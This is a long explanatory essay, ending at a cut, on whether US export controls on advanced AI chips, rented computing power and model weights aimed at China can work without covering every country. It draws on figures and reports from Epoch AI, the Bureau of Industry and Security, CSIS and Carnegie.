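# Whether AI chip, compute and model restrictions aimed at one country can be credible without universal coverage

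## What is being restricted, and what "credible" and "universal" mean

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that AI built on such chips could help China's military and intelligence services. A targeted restriction is a rule meant to deny goods, computing power or models to one named country, whatever its legal wording. The United States has extended its rules to other countries three times: to parts of the Middle East in 2023, to the whole world (on paper) in January 2025, and to five more countries in November 2026. Each time, the main worry was that chips were reaching China through other countries, or that Chinese companies were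 using them there.

Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market, asked for permission to sell its Blackwell generation of chips to China, but the Trump administration never gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Yet until November 2026, a company in Singapore could buy advanced AI chips for its data center without a license, and Chinese firms could rent time on them, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* explains. In The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, the investor Stephen Wu described Nvidia chips sitting in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Whether this access makes the ban on China useless or only partly effective depends on what the ban is meant to do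 and on what "covering everyone" would mean.

### Chips, rented computing power and models

Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw 3D images in video games. GPUs do many simple multiplications at once, which suits them to training AI models, since training consists mostly of multiplications. The computer repeatedly runs text or images through the model, measures the error, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it.

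One chip cannot train a large AI model in a practical amount of time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H200, two generations behind the company's newest chips, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed on sixteen-bit numbers. One H200 would therefore need 10^10 seconds, or a little over 300 years. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days if they all ran at full speed, which real clusters do not. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between them also matters. This helps regulators, because the quantities are large, few companies make the chips, and the equipment is bulky. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons.

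Chinese firms can also use chips without importing them, by renting computing power in another country's data center, which is called remote access. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service was not an export, because the seller sent the customer no commodity, software or technology. A November 2026 rule requires a license for chips bound for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the rule as a significant exception to that advice. Renting has one advantage for a regulator, because cloud companies already meter usage for billing and can in principle cut a customer off, whereas the United States has little leverage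 over a chip once it is in China (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

Restrictions can also cover a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and even a very large model's weights fit on a portable drive. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, created the first US export category for weights, limited to the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The November 2026 rule removed that category, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes.

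### How a US export control works

The basic tool is a license requirement. It can depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what the recipient will do with it. For example, sellers need a license to ship to companies named on the Entity List, such as the Chinese technology firm Huawei. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

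A license requirement works as a ban only if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses the applications. Under a presumption of denial it normally does, while under case-by-case review it has no stated leaning. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Among other conditions, a seller's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Reuters cites licensing data from a congressional committee showing approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025, when President Trump first allowed the H200 sales, and May 2026.

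To decide which chips qualify, the January rule uses total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed on which US rules base their thresholds:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of 2 reflects that a multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition. Multiplying by bit length puts a chip that works quickly on short numbers on the same scale as one that works more slowly on long ones. An H200 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on sixteen-bit numbers, which gives the TPP of 15,832 listed in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The January rule set a TPP limit of 21,000 and a second limit on memory speed. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit at 20,919, while Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is well over it at 36,000.

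Any such threshold gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just below it. After the 2022 controls covered Nvidia's best chips, the company made versions for China, the A800 and H800, whose links to other chips ran at a reduced 400 gigabytes a second. BIS changed the thresholds in 2023 to cover those too, and Nvidia then released the H20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). By then the Chinese company DeepSeek already had H800s, which it used to train the model that set off a fall in US stocks in January 2025.

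License requirements use country groups to specify which destinations they cover. The most important here is D:5, which contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules add it by name. Groups D:1 and D:4 add more countries that the US regards as security or missile-proliferation concerns. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exports of advanced AI chips to about 40 countries needed a license before November 2026. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were not among them.

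Since October 2023, the rules have also required a license for any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever in the world it wants the chips. This had an odd result in January 2026, when a Chinese company that wanted H200s in Shanghai got case-by-case review, while the same company wanting them for its own data center in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial.

Most of these chips are made entirely outside the United States, so US law needs another basis for controlling them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS used it against Huawei in 2020 and has broadened it since. By December 2024 one version covered foreign chipmaking machines containing any US-origin chip, and it counted chips made on American machines as US-origin. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority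 to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that in practice this definition includes every chip on earth.

### Who controls the supply

American companies, above all Nvidia and AMD, design the leading AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the current generation. Japan supplies other essential chipmaking equipment, and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea supply memory. CSIS counts Germany among the countries that hold chokepoints in the supply chain.

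China has its own chip designers and manufacturers, including Huawei and SMIC, but they produce far less. Tang and Tran report an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that factories in China were expected to make that year.

The supply chain is narrow, which makes it easier to control, but it spans several countries. After the October 2022 rules, a US official acknowledged to Reuters that unilateral controls would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join. The foreign direct product rule partly addresses this problem by letting Washington claim authority over Dutch or Japanese machines. It also puts foreign companies under American law without their governments' consent, and CSIS finds that no ally has a meaningful equivalent to the rule.

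### Three things "universal" can mean

People who say that a restriction must be universal to work may have any of three quite different things in mind.

Supplier coverage means that every country able to supply the item applies the restriction. Without it, the target buys from another supplier. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park 2026) recounts how the United States persuaded Japan in 2023 to restrict exports of key chipmaking equipment, despite worries in Tokyo about Chinese retaliation and lost sales. The Netherlands introduced its own license requirement the same year. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main forum in which governments agree lists of sensitive civilian technology, was of little help because it works by consensus, has Russia as a member, and declares in its founding document that it targets no state or group of states. Members of Congress have since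 proposed a blunter approach, a bill that would give Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to show progress toward American standards before the Commerce Department stepped in under the foreign direct product rule, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2026).

Destination coverage means that exports to every country need permission, even if only one country is the target. It is meant to stop diversion, in which a controlled item moves from a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one, and to monitor data centers that rent to the target. The clearest example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide license requirement and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners were exempt. Most other countries could buy up to set limits or through approved data centers, and China, Russia and North Korea were among those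 facing a presumption of denial. A customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs.

Restrictions can cover every supplier without covering every destination, and vice versa. If every supplier refused to sell chips to China but sold them freely to Singapore, China could still rent computing power there or smuggle chips out. If the United States checked its chip shipments to every country but Japan and South Korea sold freely, China could buy from them instead.

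Equal obligation is a much stronger requirement, under which the same limit binds every country, including those that wrote the rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention meets it by banning chemical weapons for all its members, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not, because it recognizes five nuclear-armed states. For AI, an equal obligation might be a cap on the size of training runs that applied in California as well as in Beijing. No US chip rule comes close to this. The January 2026 rule is deliberately unequal, since one of its stated aims is that the destination country's advanced computing capabilities should not exceed those of the United States.

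### Four tests of credibility

"Credible" is just as ambiguous. A restriction can be credible to the officials who run it, to allies deciding whether to join, or to the country it targets, and each judges credibility differently.

Restrictions succeed as denial if the target ends up with materially less than it would have had without them, so some smuggling does not by itself mean failure. This is hard to measure because Beijing also rations imports of foreign chips, in some cases reportedly approving them only if the buyer also takes domestic ones, so part of any shortfall is China's own choice. Tang and Tran add that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow it, or shape the conditions under which it develops. Until it does, nobody can say how much denial is enough.

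A restriction is durable if the government keeps it even when doing so has drawbacks or when trading it away would bring gains. The AI Diffusion Rule was not at all durable. Days before it was due to take effect in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Two months after the May announcement, BIS lifted a license requirement on chip-design software once China had agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.

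Participation refers to whether other suppliers and transit countries apply the rule too. It overlaps with supplier coverage but is broader, because a country that makes no advanced AI chips, such as Malaysia, can still decide how closely to check who buys and rents them. Participation also depends more on conduct than on law. CSIS concludes that most allies have the power to control chips and chipmaking equipment outside the international lists, so a gap between their rules and Washington's may be due to willingness or enforcement capacity.

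Restrictions meet the test of assurance if the target believes that accepting limits will be reciprocated and not exploited. US officials have mostly not tried to meet this test. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw the first chip controls, said of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." That gave Chinese officials little reason to think restraint would be reciprocated. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that keeping chips out of China does not require its consent. However, that consent is needed if the goal is for China to limit what it builds with the chips it has.

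The Blackwell ban has done well on the durability test so far, surviving a change of president and heavy lobbying by Nvidia, then the most valuable company in the world. But it failed on participation, because data centers in Southeast Asia kept buying advanced chips and renting them to Chinese firms, which weakened denial. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts over US* describes research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwells. The ban may still have achieved something, since Chinese labs may have had fewer of these chips than they would have bought openly. But Washington could not have closed the route through Johor by being firmer about direct sales.

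There are three main views about what to do. The first is to restrict only the one country that matters and deal with leaks as they appear, because a narrow rule is cheaper to run and easier to defend at home. The second is to bind every country, because any exempt country becomes a route to the target and any exempt power gives the others a reason to refuse. The third is to combine a common rule with separate deals and penalties for particular countries, as governments have done with nuclear technology.

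## The case for restricting one country

The best-known advocate of restricting China alone is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. In January 2026, as the US government prepared to allow H200 chip sales to China, he said at Davos that "it would be a big mistake to ship these chips" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He told Axios the same month that "we really can cut off the supply chain" (Mishra, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Chips To China Is Like Selling Nukes*, 2026).

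Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it stands to gain from the restrictions it recommends. A Chinese commentator in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says commercial interest is the real motive. But analysts at several Washington think tanks make a similar argument to Anthropic's, and the steps of that argument can be checked whatever the motive.

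### One rival and a few suppliers

The argument starts from the claim that only China could overtake the United States. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition between the two, describes China as "the only country besides the US with well-resourced, highly talented AI labs". Anthropic fears that the Chinese government would use the most capable models to break into other countries' computer systems and to automate surveillance, which until now has needed large numbers of human enforcers. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can independently find software flaws and chain them into an attack. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have been able to use it first. On this view, checking a buyer in Brazil or Poland takes effort and loses goodwill but does little to reduce the danger.

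Chips are the one important AI input that outsiders can withhold from China. China has skilled researchers, and Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Export rules cannot change either of those. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

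Much of the restrictions' effect comes from the controls on chipmaking tools. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and AI capabilities, explained how in a September 2026 report on Huawei. SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. That slows production, raises costs and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell.

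A rule aimed at one buyer still has to cover suppliers, because Chinese firms buy from sellers outside the controls. Huawei hopes to get around its density problem by stacking layers of circuitry, and most of the machines that bond those layers are not under export control. Besi, a Dutch company, leads the market for one type of these machines. China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favors tighter controls, complains that Washington has not yet carried out its own plan to press allies to match American rules instead of filling orders American companies must refuse.

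### What a partial ban is supposed to achieve

Advocates argue that a chip shortage delays China and makes it spend more, even if some chips get through. Few of them expect the controls to stop every chip.

By Epoch's rough figures, a Chinese company that has to buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia pays about 3.4 times as much for the same arithmetic, before counting the extra electricity and engineering. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, costs around $40,000 and Huawei's best chip perhaps $20,000, but the B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic at its rated speed. The true ratio is uncertain because Huawei's price is Epoch's assumption.

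The argument about time is that a lab with fewer chips also finds fewer ways to improve its training methods, because researchers find them by running experiments on chips. In Anthropic's words, "Algorithmic improvements are both a function and a multiplier of compute". As AI systems take over more of the research, the advantage of having more chips should compound faster. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed the remaining loopholes.

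*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that AI companies slow down the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Qian quotes the essay's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. A bigger lead would then allow more caution. But none of the people Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer about how big a lead would be enough, and Amodei's own formula is "as large as possible". A government that follows that formula may never feel its lead is large enough to slow down, in which case the time gained through the controls would not be used for safety work.

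The rest of the case is about diplomacy. The United States issued its October 2022 rules alone and then brought in Japan and the Netherlands, but it abandoned the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule within four months. A treaty would take longer, and China could keep buying chips during the negotiations. Amodei's plan therefore puts agreement with authoritarian governments last, after steps by individual companies and by democracies together. Anthropic adds that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Xiang Ligang, the commentator in the Sputnik article, calls it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

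The claim that a narrow rule spares allies is weaker than it was. Anthropic wants the US government to close loopholes, several of which are in third countries, as acknowledged in the November 2026 rule. A targeted restriction can start narrow and grow each time somebody finds a way around it.

### How far ahead the United States is

If a leaky control still works, China should have much less computing power than it would have had otherwise. The best estimates of what it has come from Epoch AI. In October 2026, Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and production data to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. A separate Epoch analysis counted by owner instead of location and found that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, a share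 that had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that these make up roughly a third of China's total, which would raise its share to about 7.5 percent.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count, gave the United States about 75 percent and China 15 percent. It covered only large computing clusters, not every chip, so the drop in China's share from 15 to 10 percent may come from the change of method. All these estimates put the American advantage at at least five to one. They understate what Chinese labs can use, because China's share excludes the chips that its companies rent abroad.

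They also don't show how much of the difference the controls caused. Chinese labs have less money than their American rivals, so they would have bought fewer chips even without controls. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But there is good evidence that Chinese labs would have bought more chips than they did. Anthropic cites a Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of access to the restricted American chips "huge, really huge", and the volume of chip sales that Washington has approved since December 2025 also suggests this.

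Models are harder to compare. The most useful measure is the age of the American model that a new Chinese model matches. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to the American models of the day. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found it fairly steady.

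In July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind American models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By late November, after a run of American releases, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the lag at up to nine months.

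Percentage comparisons of US and Chinese models look very different. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the gap had largely closed, to 2.7 percent. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar finding by Bloomberg Intelligence from October 2026, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Yet on Artificial Analysis's index in late November, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which was 28 percent below Claude Fable 5.2's 65. These figures depend heavily on the difficulty of the test, because if every strong model scores above 80, a big difference in ability may show up as two points.

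The size of the gap also depends on the kind of task. In July, Kimi K3, an earlier version, became the first Chinese model to top a popular coding leaderboard. The same month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest leading models at cyberattack tasks, which are among the ones that worry Anthropic most. Lag in months is probably the best single measure of the gap, and nearly all estimates for 2026 fall between four and nine months. But if AI progress has sped up as much as Amodei says, a seven-month lag now means a larger gap in capability than it did in 2023.

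Seven months is a short lag for a country with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese labs have talented staff, exploit loopholes in the controls, and practice distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Critics conclude instead that computing power matters less than Anthropic thinks. Anthropic's account is plausible but hard to refute, because Anthropic can take a wide gap as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as proof that they need tightening.

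The November 2026 rule offers a partial test. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, has delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. If the lag grows during 2027, that would suggest rented chips had done much to limit it. But American companies were also strengthening their defenses against distillation that autumn, so the two effects will be difficult to separate.

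### Whether China can build its own chips

The main objection to restricting one country is that it pushes that country to develop its own substitutes. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes Huawei's plan to make the processors, memory and packaging itself. Huawei has bought over $9 billion of chipmaking tools and set up a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign ones.

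Software could strengthen the effect. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is good partly because leading AI labs' demanding use of it exposes faults, which Nvidia then fixes. A ban sends Chinese labs to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and could start the same cycle. Epoch accepts this but thinks the cycle is at an early stage. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

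Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips. The table below gives Epoch's median estimates of each company's output in H100 equivalents. The H100 was Nvidia's leading chip in 2022, and a chip with twice its rated speed counts as two H100s.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
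| Output in 2028, in H100 equivalents | about 1 million, using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | nearly 100 million |

Epoch estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of its uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would produce two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still put Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's chips improve so quickly.

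Memory is the tightest constraint. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. The main producers are SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory, which suits only some of the work of running a model.

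Epoch also tried assumptions that favor Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production grew eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

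These comparisons omit other Chinese makers of AI chips, such as Cambricon, although they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. They also omit the chips that Google and Amazon make. The gap is narrower for work that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, which often includes generating a model's answers word by word. Measured by how much data the chips can move, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's instead of 1 percent, and Huawei's best chip already roughly matches Nvidia's B300 per dollar.

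A more serious problem is that a small share can still be a lot of chips. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 matches 88 clusters of 10,000 H100s each, and one such cluster could in theory pass the European Union's threshold for systemic risk in under two weeks. The reply therefore works well if the goal is to keep China behind, which depends on relative amounts, but badly if the goal is to stop China from ever building a model with a particular dangerous ability. One lab with enough chips and time could build such a model while the country as a whole stayed far behind.

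### Whether China can manage with fewer chips

Chinese labs have also found ways to get more out of the chips they have. Kyle Chan, an analyst who testified to a House committee in April 2026, says that American controls, weaker domestic chips and a shortage of capital pushed them toward algorithmic solutions. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only a few of the model's many sub-networks for each word or piece of a word, so a very large model needs only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one. DeepSeek has also changed how its models read long texts. A standard model compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek's version selects a limited number of earlier words to compare. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks this skill at adapting models to the available hardware could make the controls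 less effective.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's efficiency made export controls more important. A method that makes every chip ten times as useful does the same for American labs once they learn it, and they have more chips, so the ratio of effective compute between the two countries stays the same. But reaching a given level of ability then takes a tenth as many chips. Efficiency, like Huawei's production, therefore undermines a policy of absolute denial much more than a policy of staying ahead.

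### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia, which has the most to lose, welcomed the decision to allow H200 sales, saying that it "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America" and would help the company compete, according to International Business Times UK. The broader argument is that money from Chinese customers pays for American research, and that under a ban that money goes to Huawei.

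The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors tight controls, doubts that selling American chips to China would hold Huawei back. It expects Beijing to guarantee demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington allows, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Beijing's rationing of H200 imports in 2026 fits that prediction. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that factories could not make enough AI chips to meet world demand in 2026. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips it would have sold to China, so the ban costs it little. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand. Asia shows early signs of slack. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centers there had spare capacity after Washington tightened the rules on renting to Chinese firms.

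### What would settle the disagreement

The strength of the objection depends largely on one Chinese company, the memory maker CXMT. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will increase the number of silicon wafers it starts for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. If CXMT falls behind that schedule, or too many of its HBM stacks are faulty, Huawei will stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output and the objection will look weak for the rest of the decade. If CXMT gets well ahead of schedule, the speed and quality of Huawei's processors will become the main limit, and it will matter a good deal whether stacked circuitry works before 2030, when Epoch expects it to.

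Another useful test is whether a Chinese lab can train a model entirely on Chinese chips that comes within a few months of the best American one. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's system, so the answer may come soon. On lost revenue, the useful evidence is what Chinese companies buy when they can choose freely. If they choose Nvidia and Huawei's orders fall, the ban has been helping Huawei. If Beijing does not let them choose, it would have protected Huawei even without the ban.

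The objection applies equally to export rules that cover every country. A worldwide license requirement would still keep Nvidia's chips out of China, so Beijing would have the same reason to build its own, and American companies would also risk losing sales in other markets. Neither kind of rule applies to chips that China makes and uses at home, such as a cluster of Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. Only an obligation that applied equally to all countries would cover those chips.

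## The case for rules that cover every country

Two different proposals are called universal rules. The first, destination coverage, is meant to stop American chips from reaching China through other countries, and it places no requirements on American AI labs. The second, equal obligation, would also limit what those labs may build, on the theory that a sufficiently dangerous AI is a threat no matter who makes it.

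People who want to restrict only China can readily support destination coverage. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment, reports that Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the AI Diffusion Rule's approach in the Wall Street Journal. They would find it harder to support an equal obligation, because it would give up the American lead that Amodei wants to widen.

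### Why license exports to every country

The main argument for covering every destination country is that a partial rule moves smuggling instead of stopping it. After the United States extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. In May 2025, Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would move it again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Washington added five countries, including Brazil, to its controls in November 2026.

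The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives much the same reason, citing reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. A worldwide license requirement would let officials examine any suspicious sale and show them where the chips were and who was using them, which they often did not know.

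Officials also wanted to stop bargaining country by country. After the 2023 controls, the Emirati company G42 had to negotiate for months to get Nvidia chips. It agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. The Biden administration considered the result a success but could not repeat the process for dozens of countries. A single rule with standard terms would let foreign companies know in advance what they had to do.

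### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

BIS put places such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Taiwan in the exempt top tier because their governments worked to prevent diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Buyers there needed no license if they certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent out enough computing power for an outsider to train a top model. A company from a lower tier could not qualify by opening a German subsidiary, because the exemption depended on where the ultimate parent had its headquarters.

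The rule changed little for the bottom tier, which included China. A buyer in the middle tier could get chips by any of four routes. The table converts the limits into H100s, each of which has a TPP of 15,824.

| Route for a middle-tier country | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP for the whole country through 2027 | 50,000 |
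| Approved company from any country outside the bottom tier | 5.06 billion TPP per company per country by 2027 | 320,000 |
| Approved company from the top tier | 7 percent of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one country | varies |

A government could double its country's cap of 50,000 advanced GPUs by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American ones, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

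The 50,000-chip cap, which attracted most of the attention, applied to buyers who had not accepted American requirements on cybersecurity, staff vetting and suppliers. Chips bought by approved companies did not count toward it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Three approved companies in one country could have held a total of 960,000 H100s. The cap therefore worked mainly as pressure on buyers to accept the requirements.

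The limits on approved companies were meant instead to keep the most powerful models in the United States. BIS estimated how big a cluster the most advanced models would need, then set the 320,000 figure at roughly what they had needed a year earlier. American cloud companies with approved status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than a quarter outside the top tier of countries.

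Even this rule had a large gap, because the exemption for small orders applied to each buyer separately. Someone who set up ten shell companies could import 17,000 H100s a year without a license, so requiring permission everywhere does not remove the need to find out who a buyer really is. Carnegie recommended cutting the exemption to about 300 chips, which would still cover most university research.

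### Why allies and companies objected

The top tier left out 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27, including Poland and Portugal. India and Israel were also excluded, and both complained. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy its chips without limits, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The tiers also lacked one advantage of a universal rule, which can treat all trading partners equally, as trade law generally requires.

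American companies objected even more strongly. Oracle, which builds data centers around the world, called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily count on American AI. Nvidia and AMD argued that those countries would turn to Chinese suppliers.

The last of these arguments was weak in 2025. Biden administration officials saw no evidence that China could export many AI chips, and Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced chips. Huawei's low output in 2026 suggests that the officials were right for the time being. But countries that resent American limits can do other damage. Japan and the Netherlands could relax their own controls on chipmaking equipment, and Washington would then have gained destination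 coverage but lost supplier coverage.

The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, citing the burden on companies and tension with partners relegated to "second-tier" status (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). Since BIS never enforced the rule, there is no direct evidence of how much diversion it would have prevented.

Carnegie thought the rule's basic structure was sound but proposed that Washington admit the whole European Union, Israel and Switzerland to the top tier, tell other countries that they could earn a place there, and give India a higher cap. These changes would have answered many of the complaints. But each country that moved up would have reduced the rule's coverage, because most buyers there would no longer have needed a license.

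### The worldwide licensing plan of March 2026

The Trump administration then considered a rule that covered more countries than Biden's. Its draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Close allies would have lost their exemption, and the conditions would have depended on the size of the order.

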